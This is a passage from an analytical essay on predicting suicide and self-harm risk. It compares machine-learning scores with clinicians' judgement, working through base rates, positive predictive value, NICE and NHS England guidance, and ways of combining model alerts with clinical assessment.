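The third argument draws on the philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea of testimonial injustice, which occurs when a listener gives a speaker less credence than the speaker deserves. *The role of clinicians in the looping effect* accepts that it is reasonable to doubt a known liar and uses the term only for doubt that comes from prejudice about a group. Psychiatric patients are especially likely to face such prejudice because of the stereotype that mental illness makes people unreliable or unstable.

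McCradden and colleagues give three invented examples of how a score could add to the problem:

- A patient comes to a psychiatric emergency department and asks for help with distressing suicidal thoughts. A model predicts that the need is not urgent, because of an old diagnosis of borderline personality disorder, and staff refer the patient back to outpatient care.
- A woman needs opioids after surgery. She has used them safely for chronic pain for over ten years, but software gives her a high risk of addiction. Her doctor decides that she is an unreliable narrator and refuses.
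- A patient who has agreed to social-media monitoring jokes, after a day of bad news, about jumping off the balcony. The software alerts the psychiatrist. The patient denies being suicidal, and the psychiatrist applies for a compulsory assessment anyway.

The examples show how a score could displace testimony, but not how often it does. They also differ in strength. The surgical patient has ten years of experience to support what she says, while the doctor has only the score. In the third example, the psychiatrist has good reason to ask questions, because people sometimes hide suicidal plans, but wrongs the patient by applying for compulsion without giving the answers any weight.

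A supporter of statistical prediction can reply that discounting a denial is not prejudice if many people with similar records deny suicidal thoughts and later attempt suicide. This is correct as a point about probability. But the patient can, at least in principle, persuade a doctor who doubts her, while nothing she says can change a score computed from her past records.

Testimonial injustice can already arise from the ordinary imbalance of power between doctor and patient. Madeira and colleagues fear that AI software will amplify this injustice by attaching a number to disbelief of the patient and repeating it throughout a service. They call the result "machine-credentialed disbelief".

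Both papers propose epistemic humility as the remedy. Madeira and colleagues use the term to mean recognising uncertainty, knowing the limits of one's knowledge, and engaging respectfully with other sources, including the patient. McCradden and colleagues apply it to the clinician's expertise as well as the software's, so the psychiatrist in Case A should not ignore the score. She should treat the score as a reason to ask again and the woman's answers as evidence, but epistemic humility does not determine how much weight to give each.

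### Records that repeat old judgements

Clinicians' past judgements enter a model through its data. McCradden and colleagues mention poor diagnostic labels and stigmatising descriptions in patients' notes. They add that people from under-represented groups may appear more severely ill in the data because barriers to care delay their treatment. Madeira and colleagues similarly say that histories of coercion may reflect social inequality more than illness.

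An invented example shows how this can become circular. Suppose a service treats two groups of 1,000 patients, and 100 people in each group have a crisis during the year. Staff detain 60 people from the first group and 30 from the second. A model trained to predict detention will give the first group an average risk of 6% and the second 3%, although both groups are equally ill. Staff then watch the first group more closely, notice more of its crises, and detain 70 people from it the next year. The prediction now looks too low, and retraining raises it to 7%.

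A model that predicts deaths by suicide is better protected from staff habits in diagnosis than one that predicts staff decisions, because fitting will give little weight to a diagnosis that does not help to predict deaths. McCradden and colleagues and Madeira and colleagues argue that records can carry such habits forward, but they do not measure how much this distorts any particular psychiatric model.

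The argument also does not show that clinicians would do better, since clinicians made the original judgements and their successors read the same charts. It does show that agreement between a clinician and a score may be weaker evidence than it seems. If the psychiatrist and the model both rely on a colleague's diagnosis from ten years ago, they may agree only because of that diagnosis. The psychiatrist, however, can examine the patient and decide that the diagnosis was wrong.

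### Clinicians disbelieve patients too

The obvious objection is that patients who avoid a biased model will still face a biased clinician. *Epistemic injustice in psychiatry* describes three real patients, with their details changed, who told the truth and came to harm because they were not believed. Honesty can also count against patients who disclose psychotic symptoms despite the risk of detention, because a psychiatrist may conclude that they are too ill to hide them.

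Clinicians also disagree with one another and are inconsistent in their own judgements, so the outcome depends partly on who is on duty. *Ethical trade-offs in AI for mental health* cites an estimate that general practitioners fail to diagnose depression correctly in about half of cases. The estimate does not cover psychiatrists, but general practitioners make most initial diagnoses of depression.

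People who favour clinicians can admit all this and reply that a patient can correct a clinician's misunderstanding, bring a relative, or ask for another doctor. *Spiritually significant hallucinations* reports a proposal by the philosopher Drożdżowicz that health professionals have a duty to seek out patients' accounts of their own experience. Meeting that duty requires a conversation, and a model that computes scores from coded records does not have one. One doctor's prejudice also affects only that doctor's patients, whereas a fault in a widely used model affects everyone it scores.

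This is a good reply, but it assumes that clinicians have time to listen and that patients have some power to object, which may not be true when a rushed doctor sees a detained patient. The point about widespread faults also answers Mullainathan's argument that a biased model is easier to correct than biased people. The reply therefore supports requiring someone to hear the patient before anything happens, but it does not show that this person will predict more accurately.

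### Predicting and deciding

McCradden and colleagues argue that even a perfectly reliable model would not settle what to do, because it usually does only part of what a good decision requires. They cite a study by Jacobs and colleagues about a model that predicts which patients will stop taking an antidepressant. Clinicians thought the model could be very useful, but only as one consideration among several. For example, a patient might reasonably choose the drug she is more likely to stop taking if the alternative once made her gain a lot of weight.

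A little decision theory makes the difference exact. Let *p* be the probability that a patient will come to harm without help. Let *B* be the benefit of acting if the danger is real, and *H* the harm of acting if it is not. Acting is worthwhile when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, or equivalently when *p* > *H* ÷ (*B* + *H*).

If the benefit of phoning a patient in real danger is 99 times the harm of an unnecessary call, the call is worthwhile at any risk above 1%. If the benefit of detaining a patient in real danger is only four times the harm of an unnecessary detention, detention is worthwhile only at a risk above 20%. Under these assumptions, a patient with a 5% risk should get the call but not be detained.

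A risk model estimates only *p*, the probability of the outcome. The benefit of acting depends on whether the action works and what else the service could offer. The harm depends partly on the person, since detention may do more damage to someone who found an earlier admission traumatic, or who would afterwards avoid the only doctor they trust. Madeira and colleagues give the therapeutic relationship enough weight to argue that a more accurate suicide model could be worse overall than a less accurate one used cautiously, if it led to more unnecessary coercion.

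A prediction also may not identify anything staff can change. *Identifying Causal Risk Factors for Violence among Discharged Patients* examined two checklists in UK patients who had left medium-security hospitals. The items were poor at identifying who would be violent over the next 12 months, and the predictive approach did not show which factors staff should target to prevent violence. More accurate predictions might not have shown this either, because some strong predictors, such as a patient's age, cannot be changed.

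Developers make value judgements too, and users may not notice them. *Ethical trade-offs in AI for mental health* gives the example of a tool that reports only "positive" or "negative" for depression, based on a threshold its developers have already chosen. If depression is more common in women than in men, giving both sexes the same sensitivity and specificity will ordinarily require different thresholds. A man and a woman with the same estimated probability could then receive different results.

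Among defenders of statistical tools, Mossman and Sellke grant that the tools raise "serious moral problems", and Imrey and Dawid do not regard accuracy as the only legitimate basis for choosing a method. A follower of Meehl can therefore let the clinician decide and still insist that she take *p* from the rule. Such a follower would then disagree with those who favour leaving the decision to the clinician only about whether she may change *p* herself.

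In Case A, the psychiatrist can accept the model's estimate and still decide against admission without predicting better than the model. But if she says the plans for the summer make an attempt less likely than the score implies, she is making her own prediction, and Meehl's evidence counts against her.

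## The case against allocating care by predicted risk

Some researchers and clinicians object to letting estimates of a patient's risk influence who gets care. Meehl's followers and the defenders of clinical judgement both accept this use of the estimates, though they disagree about who should make them. The objectors argue that neither clinicians nor algorithms can predict suicide or self-harm well enough to sort patients into high and low risk. They think services should instead assess every patient properly and plan care around that patient's problems and wishes, an approach known as needs-based assessment. English national guidance now recommends a similar approach.

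Critics object to allocating care by predicted risk, but everyone in the debate agrees that a man who tells a nurse he means to jump tonight needs help tonight.

### What 53 studies found

*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies of models that predicted suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. The studies, 30 of them from the United States, covered 35 million records and 249,000 suicides and episodes of self-harm. Thirty-six were cohort studies, which mostly follow a whole group of patients and count how many have the outcome. The other 17 were case-control studies, which select people who have had the outcome and compare them with people who have not.

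The quality was poor. Spittal and colleagues judged 26 studies to be at high risk of bias and 24 at unclear risk, which leaves three at low risk. Their pooled results were:

| Outcome and design | Estimates | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, cohort | 12 | 0.69 | 45% | 95% | 6% |
| Self-harm, cohort | 20 | 0.80 | 46% | 95% | 17% |
| Self-harm, case-control | 13 | 0.93 | 82% | 91% | 16% |
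| Suicide or self-harm, cohort | 7 | 0.80 | 46% | 93% | 9% |

The models' sensitivity ranged from 45% to 82%, but it exceeded 46% only in the case-control studies. In the cohort studies, the models rated as low risk more than half of the people who later harmed or killed themselves. At least 83% of the people the models flagged did not go on to do so.

Even the 6% for suicide is generous for an ordinary clinic, because it assumes that 0.7% of patients die by suicide. One of the largest studies in the review followed US mental-health outpatients for 90 days. The 5% of patients with the highest scores accounted for 48% of the suicides, which is about as good as these models get, and the PPV was still only 0.3%. (The review's negative predictive values for self-harm, 90% and 96%, must contain an error. At the stated base rate of 2.1%, someone who called every patient low risk would be right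 97.9% of the time.)

Spittal and colleagues concluded that the models are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment, and are no better than the older paper scales. They also checked the models against 12 principles for a sound screening programme. The models met one principle, that researchers adequately understand how common the problem is and whom it affects. They partly met another, that services agree on what to do after a positive result.

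Two of these findings need qualifying. The comparison with paper scales relies on earlier reviews of those scales, so it does not show how both methods perform on the same patients. Where a study reported several thresholds, Spittal and colleagues used the one that flags the top 5% of patients. When an outcome is rare, that choice alone puts specificity close to 95%, and it also limits sensitivity.

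### Why most alarms are false

A test with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95% is slightly better than the average cohort result. Suppose a service uses it to predict suicide attempts among 100,000 outpatients with a base rate of 0.12% and 10,000 emergency patients with a base rate of 2.4%.

| | Outpatients | Emergency patients |
|---|---|---|
| Will attempt suicide | 120 | 240 |
| Correctly flagged | 60 | 120 |
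| Missed | 60 | 120 |
| False alarms | 4,994 | 488 |
| Correctly not flagged | 94,886 | 9,272 |
| PPV | 60 ÷ 5,054 = 1.2% | 120 ÷ 608 = 20% |

The test is equally good in both groups, and only the base rate makes the PPV differ.

A shorter calculation gives the same answer. A flag multiplies the odds of the outcome by sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity), here 0.50 ÷ 0.05 = 10. Statisticians call this multiplier the positive likelihood ratio, and in the pooled studies it ran from 6.5 to 9.9. Spittal and colleagues applied a multiplier of 10 to one-year base rates from other research:

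| Outcome within a year | Base rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2.0% | 17% |
| Self-harm after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 6.5% | 41% |
| Repeat self-harm after hospital treatment for it | 16% | 66% |

The last two rows look more promising, but a service usually has to plan for the coming days or weeks, when fewer people have the outcome. In the four weeks after leaving a psychiatric hospital, 2.1% of patients harm themselves, compared with 6.5% within a year. At the four-week rate, even a model with a multiplier of 20 would have a PPV of only 30%.

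Opponents of allocating care by predicted risk sometimes misread the PPV. *Letter to Education Providers and Members of Psychological Professions Workforce Stakeholder Group* (2023), which asked professional bodies and educators to promote the national guideline, took a PPV below 5% to mean that the tools "are wrong over 95% of the time". PPV describes only the patients a tool flags. The test in the outpatient example has a PPV of 1.2% but classifies 94.9% of all patients correctly. That accuracy is not a reason to use the test, because classifying everyone as low risk would be correct for 99.9% of patients.

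### Why case-control studies look better

A case-control study can make the same test look excellent. Suppose researchers recruit 1,000 people who have attempted suicide and 1,000 who have not. The test flags 500 of the first group and 50 of the second, so its PPV is 500 ÷ 550, or 91%. The PPV is this high because the researchers chose a sample in which half the people had attempted suicide, and no clinic has a base rate of 50%.

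The review includes a Turkish study of 218 people, 45% of whom had attempted suicide, with a positive predictive value (PPV) of 84%. At a base rate of 2.1%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 12%. Spittal and colleagues corrected for this by applying the cohort studies' base rates to the case-control results, which is why the PPV in their table is 16% even though the sensitivity is 82%.

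A second problem is that the Turkish researchers compared emergency patients who had attempted suicide with healthy people, rather than with other psychiatric patients, who would be much harder to tell apart from them. An easier comparison raises sensitivity and specificity, which changing the base rate does not correct. The easier comparison probably explains some of the gap between 82% in the case-control studies and 46% in the cohorts.

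Sampling can also raise the PPV in very large datasets. In *Considerations for evaluating the practical utility of machine learning in suicide risk*, a preprint from Maryland, Kitchen, Belouali and colleagues (2025) report a PPV of 96% and a sensitivity of 47% among hospital patients when their best model flagged about the top 0.1%. They included all the suicides that met their criteria but only a capped random sample of living patients, so suicide was more common in their data than it would be in practice. They say the model needs testing on new data, and until that happens, a PPV so far above the pooled figures of 6% to 17% deserves caution.

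### What NICE and NHS England recommend

Four recommendations in the English guideline, NICE's *Self-harm* (2022), rule out allocating care by predicted risk. Under two of them, staff should not rely on "risk assessment tools and scales" to "predict future suicide or repetition of self-harm", or to decide "who should and should not be offered treatment or who should be discharged". The other two forbid "global risk stratification into low, medium or high risk" for the same purposes. These two apply to clinicians as much as to software, because a psychiatrist who writes "low risk" in the notes and discharges the patient on that basis is also stratifying by risk.

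A fifth recommendation is to focus the assessment on "the person's needs" and on how to support "their immediate and long-term psychological and physical safety". The sixth is that mental health professionals "should undertake a risk formulation as part of every psychosocial assessment". A risk formulation is an account of how a patient's risk factors fit together, and staff use it to plan treatment.

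The evidence behind the four prohibitions is thin. NICE's *Evidence review for risk assessment and formulation* (2022) looked for studies of the benefits and harms of risk assessment, explicitly including machine learning and AI. It found none that met its criteria and used the two closest. One compared assessments by emergency staff and mental-health staff, and the other compared assessments by nurses and psychiatrists. Neither study found one group better overall at identifying who would harm themselves again within a year. Neither study tested how a service's use of a risk-assessment tool affects patients.

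The committee therefore relied mostly on its own experience. It believed the tools predicted poorly, and there was some support for this. The University of Manchester's *Risk assessment scales, categories and tools should not be used to predict* summarises a study in which most scales did no better than ratings by clinicians or patients. The committee also discussed asking for research on machine learning, but decided that new evidence was unlikely to change practice.

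Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026), in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, find that decision hard to defend, given that the committee had just complained of too little evidence. They also think NICE asked too narrow a question. The reviewers looked only for studies of a tool's effect on patients, which are rare throughout medicine, and so left out a large literature on how well models predict. The committee's main fear was that services would use low scores to withhold care. Seyedsalehi and Fazel accept that this could happen, but point out that clinicians also withhold care without scores, and that nobody has measured whether it happens more often with scores or without them. They prefer the 2024 guideline of the US Departments of Veterans Affairs and Defense, which treats the effect of prediction models on suicide rates as an open question and a research priority.

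In April 2025, NHS England, which runs the health service in England, extended NICE's advice from people who have harmed themselves to everyone in mental-health care. Its guidance, *Staying safe from suicide* (2025), calls the continued use of static risk categories "unacceptable". The Royal College of Psychiatrists' *New NHSE suicide guidance will "greatly benefit vulnerable people" says RCPsych* (2025) quotes a psychiatrist who contributed to the guidance and welcomes the move away from "tick-box risk assessments". Seyedsalehi and Fazel call the extension poor practice because NHS England did not commission a new evidence review for the wider population.

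NHS England's two main reasons are that suicidal impulses can change within minutes and that many people who act on one had no plan to do so shortly beforehand. These are strong arguments against a "low risk" label that stays in the notes for weeks, but weaker ones against a 90-day probability, which does not specify when in that period the danger will come.

The second reason is what NHS England calls the "low-risk paradox": most mental-health patients who die by suicide were rated as low or no risk at their last contact. NHS England concludes that prediction does not work, but that does not follow. In the outpatient example, a flagged patient is about 19 times as likely to attempt suicide as an unflagged one, yet half of the attempts occur among unflagged patients because there are so many more of them. The paradox does show that a service which helps only its high-risk patients will miss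 many of the people it hopes to save.

NHS England's ban does not extend to violence tools or to models of psychiatric crisis like the one in Birmingham, because its guidance says that staff should manage other risks, such as violence, by different principles. NICE's recommendations are not mandatory, and clinicians remain responsible for decisions about individual patients.

### What a needs-based assessment involves

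After self-harm, NICE recommends that a mental health professional carry out a psychosocial assessment, in private and without waiting for medical treatment to finish. The professional asks what the self-harm did for the patient, what the patient values, and which treatments he or she would accept. The possible needs include therapy, social care and help with work. The professional also covers:

- **Past events** that still affect the patient.
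- **Current problems**, especially those that could change.
- **Future events** that may be difficult, such as a court date.
- **Protective factors**, such as a close family.

NICE adds that professionals should consider each episode of self-harm in its own right, because a person's reasons may differ each time. The patient and the professional then write a care plan, and the patient keeps a copy.

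NHS England illustrates the formulation with an invented patient called Jamil, who attempted suicide after his business failed and has not ruled out trying again. He is more likely to act when he drinks, has a migraine or feels that he is a burden. He is close to his brother, finds exercise helpful and hopes to start another business. The formulation gives a nurse several things to work on, including the drinking and the migraines, but it doesn't give a probability that he will try again.

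The safety plan that follows might list Jamil's warning signs, what he can do on his own, where he can go for distraction, who he can call, how to get professional help, and how to keep dangerous items out of reach. NHS England wants staff to write these plans with patients and update them as circumstances change.

In Case A, the psychiatrist would give little weight to the woman's place in the top 1% and would ask about her two emergency visits and change of medication. The psychiatrist would not rely on her denial of suicidal thoughts, because NHS England warns that patients may deny them out of shame or fear. A patient in the bottom 1% would be offered the same assessment. In Case B, staff could not use the low score as a reason to send the man home. If he had harmed himself, NICE would also forbid them to delay his assessment because of a breath or blood alcohol reading.

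Several treatments work without sorting patients by risk. Spittal and colleagues list psychological therapies, brief follow-up contact and safety planning among those that reduce repeat self-harm. They recommend that every patient treated in hospital for self-harm receive a needs-based assessment, treatment for any risk factors that can change, and proven aftercare. They also suggest that AI might be used to find those changeable factors or suggest treatments, rather than to predict risk.

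A needs-based assessment still involves judgements about danger. NHS England accepts that some patients need immediate admission, and it encourages staff to tell colleagues how worried they are and over what period, as in "I'm very concerned about their safety today". NICE tells family doctors to prioritise referrals when distress is rising or self-harm is becoming more frequent. These are graded judgements about what may happen soon, but unlike risk categories, they are tied to a reason and a short period, and staff are less likely to treat them as settled.

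Nobody has shown that formulation, the replacement for risk prediction, predicts better or saves more lives. NICE found no studies comparing risk assessment plus formulation with risk assessment alone or with neither.

### When a weak warning is enough

Defenders of risk scores can accept the arithmetic and still use a score with a low PPV if the response is cheap and harmless. The threshold rule requires expected benefit to exceed expected harm, so for a group of flagged patients, the good done by each needed intervention must outweigh the harm of the unnecessary ones that come with it. Each needed intervention comes with 83 unnecessary ones among the outpatients and about four among the emergency patients.

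Suppose the outpatient service phones everyone the test flags, each call takes half an hour, and the calls prevent one in ten attempts. Staff would make 5,054 calls and prevent six attempts, spending about 420 hours per attempt prevented. If they phoned the same number of patients at random, they would reach about six people in danger instead of 60, and spend about 4,200 hours per attempt prevented. Most of the calls to flagged patients would go to people who did not need one, but a friendly phone call does them little harm.

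Detention is different, because detaining all 608 flagged emergency patients would deprive 488 people of their liberty unnecessarily. That is slightly more than four unnecessary detentions for each needed one. On the earlier assumption that a needed detention does four times as much good as an unnecessary one does harm, the policy would do slightly more harm than good. A small change in that assumption would reverse the result, so the score could not justify detaining anyone without a separate assessment of that person.

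This exposes a weakness in Spittal and colleagues' conclusion. They considered PPVs high enough to be clinically useful only in combinations that work out at about 78% or more, and they did not tie that standard to a particular treatment. Under the threshold rule, a 78% threshold makes sense only for an action that does 3.5 times as much harm when unnecessary as it does good when needed, and few people would say that of a phone call or a course of therapy.

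Published estimates for cheaper treatments are much lower. Spittal and colleagues themselves cite a 2021 simulation of US primary care by Ross and colleagues. It found that, at 95% specificity, a programme of contact and follow-up could be cost-effective if the test's sensitivity was at least 17%, and cognitive behavioural therapy if it was at least 36%. The pooled cohort models, with sensitivity of 45% or 46%, exceed both thresholds. Another economic model found that OxMIS, a suicide-prediction tool, could be cost-effective for people with severe mental illness in UK specialist care, though Seena Fazel, one of the tool's developers, co-wrote the study. Both results come from simulations and depend on how well the treatments work.

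Spittal and colleagues reply that a threshold this high selects few people, and that more than half of those who will harm themselves fall below it and are not offered the treatment. That is a good reason to offer the treatment more widely if the service can afford to, but it does not show that offering it to the flagged patients is a waste.

The best threshold therefore depends on the response. When Kitchen and colleagues valued finding cases ten times as much as avoiding false alarms, the best threshold for their more precise models moved from the top 0.1% of patients to the top 1%. A simpler model that flagged the top 10% found 77% of the suicides among hospital patients with a PPV of 1.6%, but staff would have had about 95,000 people to follow up.

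Fazel, Runeson and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and benefits of probabilistic suicide risk tools*, make a similar point about OxSATS, a model they built from the records of 53,172 people who had gone to hospital after self-harm. It estimates the chance of suicide from 11 facts, and its online version has no fixed cut-off. They reject the claim that it would miss more than half of suicides, because its sensitivity was 82% at the main cut-off when they tested it on patients from another area. But any model can reach 82% sensitivity if staff tolerate enough false alarms, so sensitivity alone is not enough to judge one. Fazel and colleagues also want clinicians to be able to override the score, and say that nobody should use it to justify withdrawing treatment.

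The rival review *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* appeared a month after Spittal's. It identified five models that performed well on new patients and called "blanket criticisms" of such models "not evidence-based", although more than 90% of the models had never been tested outside the data used to build them. Both reviews can be right, because a few models may rank patients well and give accurate probabilities even though most people above any cut-off do not go on to self-harm or die by suicide.

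Both sides have a stake in the debate. Fazel helped develop the Oxford tools and is an author of several of the replies. Nav Kapur and Keith Hawton, two of Spittal's co-authors, did much of the research that NHS England based its guidance on.

### Who gets the scarce places

A service cannot give every patient a bed or a year of therapy. Hart, Lignou and Fazel argue in *Health Justice, Resource Allocation, and Age in Suicide Risk Assessment* that some patients will go without such care whatever method a service uses, so the useful comparison is between a tool and the way staff choose now. They agree that care a service can offer to everyone, such as a phone call, should go to everyone without sorting patients by risk.

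One defence of risk prediction uses a hypothetical example in which 1,000 people have a disease that will kill ten of them, and there is enough treatment for 100. A test with a sensitivity of 30% and a positive predictive value of 3% flags 100 people, including three of the ten. Treating those 100 saves three lives, while allocating treatment at random saves one. The example shows that a poor test can be worth using when the alternative is a lottery, but no hospital allocates care that way. A needs-based assessment might find four of the ten, which would be better than the test, or two, which would be worse.

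Hart and colleagues' most concrete example is age. In the year after going to an English emergency department for self-harm, men aged 55 and over die by suicide at a rate of 1,874 per 100,000, compared with 309 for men aged 15 to 24 and 111 for women aged 15 to 24. Yet older patients are less likely to be referred to specialist care. Hart and colleagues think giving all ages equal priority may amount to indirect discrimination. They compare it with a 2007 case in which the High Court faulted NICE for leaving clinicians to correct a discriminatory rule about a dementia drug. NICE tells staff to recognise the higher suicide rate among older people but does not advise them on how it should affect waiting lists.

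Clinicians know their patients' ages, so they hardly need a prediction model to correct for age. Hart and colleagues doubt that clinicians would give age enough weight, or the same weight for every patient, whereas a fixed rule would at least be consistent.

The patient in most danger may not be the one whom a scarce treatment would help most. An older man with a high risk score might gain little from a therapy that would greatly help a younger woman with a low one. Hart and colleagues accept that risk tools do not measure how much a patient would benefit, and so should not determine priority by themselves. They suggest using a tool to help decide who is seen first and a needs-based assessment to decide what care each person gets. But their case is largely theoretical, and they call for studies comparing such tools with how clinicians set priorities now.

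## The case for combining the two

In most health systems that use suicide risk scores, software raises an alert and a clinician decides what to do about it, much as Hart and colleagues suggest. This arrangement assumes the clinician's assessment improves on the score. Whether it does depends partly on whether the clinician and the score are estimating the same risk.

### One risk or several

In June 2019, the US National Institute of Mental Health convened a meeting on suicide-prediction algorithms. Some participants later published a framework for combining clinicians' and models' predictions. They thought researchers should study how the two methods disagree instead of treating them as competitors.

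If clinical judgement and the model's score are both imperfect measures of the same underlying risk, it makes sense to use them in series. The model scores every patient, which takes little effort, and flags those above a threshold. Clinicians then assess only the flagged patients and can remove the flag if they find no danger. Even if clinicians predict less accurately than the model on average, their assessments may improve the overall result, especially if they are most accurate with high-scoring patients.

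Clinicians and models may detect different risks. A model fitted to 90 days of outcomes might be better at detecting lasting danger, and a clinician at seeing that a patient is in danger tonight. The model might predict attempts that follow a long period of suicidal thoughts, while the clinician notices signs of an unplanned one. Or the model might do better with patients who have a diagnosed mental illness, and the clinician with those who have none. In any of these cases, a clinician who cancels an alert may be dismissing a danger that she can't easily see. The group therefore recommends using the methods in parallel when they measure different risks, so that either a high score or a clinician's concern is enough to trigger action.

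When the group published in 2021, nobody knew which of these descriptions was right. The group proposed to find out by following patients with all four combinations of high and low ratings. If both methods measure the same risk, patients rated high by only one should attempt suicide less often than patients rated high by both. If they attempt it at least as often, one method is detecting something the other misses. Clinicians would first have to record their estimates routinely on a standard scale.

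### What each rule does to accuracy

An example shows how much the choice matters. *Development and validation of the Durham Risk Score* cites a 2019 meta-analysis by Woodford and colleagues in which clinicians' predictions of self-harm had a sensitivity of 31% and a specificity of 85%. Suppose a hospital pairs these clinicians with the test from the earlier example, which has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95%. The two sets of figures come from different patients and outcomes, so the results are only illustrative. The results also assume that errors are independent. Among patients who will attempt suicide, the clinician is as likely to miss those the test catches as those it misses, and false alarms are independent in the same way.

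If the hospital acts only when the clinician and the algorithm both rate the risk high, sensitivity is 0.31 × 0.50, or about 16%. Both would wrongly flag 0.15 × 0.05, or under 1%, of the patients who will not attempt suicide, so specificity is about 99%.

If the hospital acts when either the clinician or the algorithm rates the risk high, it misses only the patients whom both miss, which is 0.69 × 0.50, or about 34%. Sensitivity is therefore about 66%, and specificity falls to 0.85 × 0.95, or about 81%.

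Among the 10,000 emergency patients in the earlier example, 240 of whom would attempt suicide, the four combinations look like this:

| Who rates the risk high | Patients | Attempt suicide | Share who attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 110 | 37 | 34% |
| Only the model | 498 | 83 | 17% |
| Only the clinician | 1,428 | 37 | 2.6% |
| Neither | 7,964 | 83 | 1.0% |

A hospital that lets clinicians cancel the model's alerts would act on the 110 patients in the top row and drop the 498 in the second row, even though more than twice as many patients in the second row will attempt suicide. A hospital that uses the methods in parallel, responding when either one flags a patient, would reach 157 of the 240 patients who will attempt suicide, but its staff would have to respond to 2,036 patients, or one in five. Compared with following the model alone, that adds 37 patients who will attempt suicide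 and 1,391 who will not.

The second row poses the biggest problem for the usual practice of letting the clinician have the last word. A flagged patient's risk is 20% before the clinician sees him, and her low rating reduces it only to 17%, because clinicians with this accuracy give low ratings to most people who later attempt suicide. Suppose the hospital's response is worthwhile at any risk above 5%. A clinician with the same specificity would have to recognise about 82% of the flagged patients who will attempt suicide, instead of 31%, for a low rating to bring a patient's risk below that level. A careful interview prompted by an alert may well be more accurate than the average assessment in Woodford's studies, but research has mostly measured clinicians' accuracy across all patients rather than among those a model has flagged.

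The better rule also depends on what the service would do in response. On the earlier assumptions, a phone call was worthwhile at a risk above 1% and detention only above 20%. Every row in the table reaches the threshold for a phone call, the last only just. That supports the critics of risk-based allocation, who would offer such cheap help to everyone. Only patients whom both the clinician and the algorithm rate high exceed the threshold for detention, and 73 of those 110 would not have attempted suicide. A service can therefore phone patients if either rates them high but consider detention only if both do, and it would still need to assess the person separately before deciding.

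### When the errors overlap

Clinicians and models use much of the same information, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. The next table keeps the accuracy of each fixed and varies only how often both are wrong about the same patient.

| Errors in common | Both required: sensitivity, specificity | Either accepted: sensitivity, specificity |
|---|---|---|
| As few as possible | 0%, 100% | 81%, 80% |
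| Independent | 16%, 99% | 66%, 81% |
| Moderate overlap (correlation of 0.3) | 22%, 97% | 59%, 83% |
| As many as possible | 31%, 95% | 50%, 85% |

In the bottom row, the hospital would do better to use the model alone. Requiring both methods to flag a patient gives the model's specificity but lower sensitivity, and accepting a flag from either gives the model's sensitivity but more false alarms. In the top row, each method finds people the other misses, as would happen if they measured different risks. Requiring both then finds nobody, while accepting either works well.

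The patients whom models flag may overlap with those whom clinicians would rate as high risk. *Machine Learning Prediction of Suicide Risk* reports that, among outpatient mental-health visits that models ranked in the top 2% for predicted suicide attempts, 99% involved patients with at least one traditional risk factor on record from the previous 12 months. For general medical outpatient visits, the share was 90%. A clinician who read those charts would usually have found a reason to worry. But she might still have rated the patient as low risk after the interview, as the psychiatrist does in Case A, so a risk factor in the chart is weak evidence about her final rating.

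A hospital can also enter the clinician's findings into the formula, as Westen and Weinberger's argument suggests, instead of relying entirely on either one. *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning* reports that adding answers from a suicide-screening interview to a records-based model improved prediction. The clinician still gathers the evidence but no longer decides how much it counts.

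### Flags at the Veterans Health Administration

VHA clinicians mark some patients' records with a "high risk for suicide" flag, so their judgements can be compared with the model's predictions. GAO's *Veteran Suicide* (2022), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, cites a 2015 VHA study of the patients whose predicted risk was above the 99.9th percentile. Only 1,253 of those 5,969 patients (21%) had a flag.

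GAO then made its own count for REACH VET, the programme in use. The model identified 98,814 veterans between February 2017 and June 2021, and 76% of them had no prior flag. Clinicians later flagged 5,438 of the veterans without a prior flag, or about 7%.

The overlap between the model's and the clinicians' high-risk groups measures agreement, not sensitivity. *Study May Help Department of Veterans Affairs Find Patients with High Risk*, the National Institute of Mental Health's press release on the 2015 study, nevertheless treats the small overlap as a sign that the model was more sensitive than the clinicians. Comparing sensitivity requires counting how many of the patients who died each method had identified. A small overlap also doesn't show that the two methods detect different risks. In the illustration, both were imperfect measures of the same thing, yet clinicians rated only 110 of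 the model's 608 flagged patients (18%) as high risk.

A missing flag may not mean that staff disagree with a high score. VHA staff base flags on suicidal thoughts or behaviour, according to slides by a researcher at the Department of Veterans Affairs (McCarthy, in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*). Someone whose high score comes from other parts of his history may therefore not qualify for one. Officials at all seven VHA facilities that GAO contacted said they already knew most of the veterans on their lists, because those veterans were in care. Most entries on the lists (72%) were for people who had appeared before.

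An official at one facility thought the programme could most help the newly diagnosed cancer patients it identified, who were often in hospital but had no contact with mental-health staff. These patients fit the case for using algorithmic prediction and clinical judgement in parallel, since a mental-health clinician cannot rate the risk of someone she has never met.

In practice REACH VET mixes the two schemes. Either a clinician or the model can flag a patient whom the other has not. When a veteran first appears on the list, a clinician must review his record and contact him rather than simply cancel the alert. The clinician decides whether his care should change, and may decide that he needs no further contact if he is listed again in a later month. McCarthy reports that staff were attempting to reach 99% of the veterans identified by September 2021, up from 43% in March 2017. All these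 figures describe the older version of the model, which the VHA replaced in June 2025.

### The two cases under each rule

In Case A, the model rates the woman's risk high and her psychiatrist rates it low. If the clinic uses the methods in series, the psychiatrist can cancel the alert, preferably recording her reason, and the woman keeps her routine appointment. With the illustrative figures and the outpatient base rate of 0.12%, a flagged patient's risk is 1.2% before the psychiatrist's rating and just under 1.0% after it. The low rating reduces the estimate only slightly, but enough to take it below the threshold for a phone call. The woman's risk is probably higher than either figure, because she is in the top 1% and the illustrative test flags about 5% of outpatients.

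If the clinic uses the two in parallel, it has to respond to the model's alert, perhaps with an earlier appointment, a review of the new medication and a safety plan. Compulsory admission would still be disproportionate, because the illustrative risk would have been only 2.4% even if the psychiatrist had agreed with the alert.

Case B shows the danger of relying on series use alone. The man in the emergency department has a low score, so the clinician has no alert to confirm, and under a strict series rule he goes home. Under parallel use, her concern is enough to keep him there for a full assessment.

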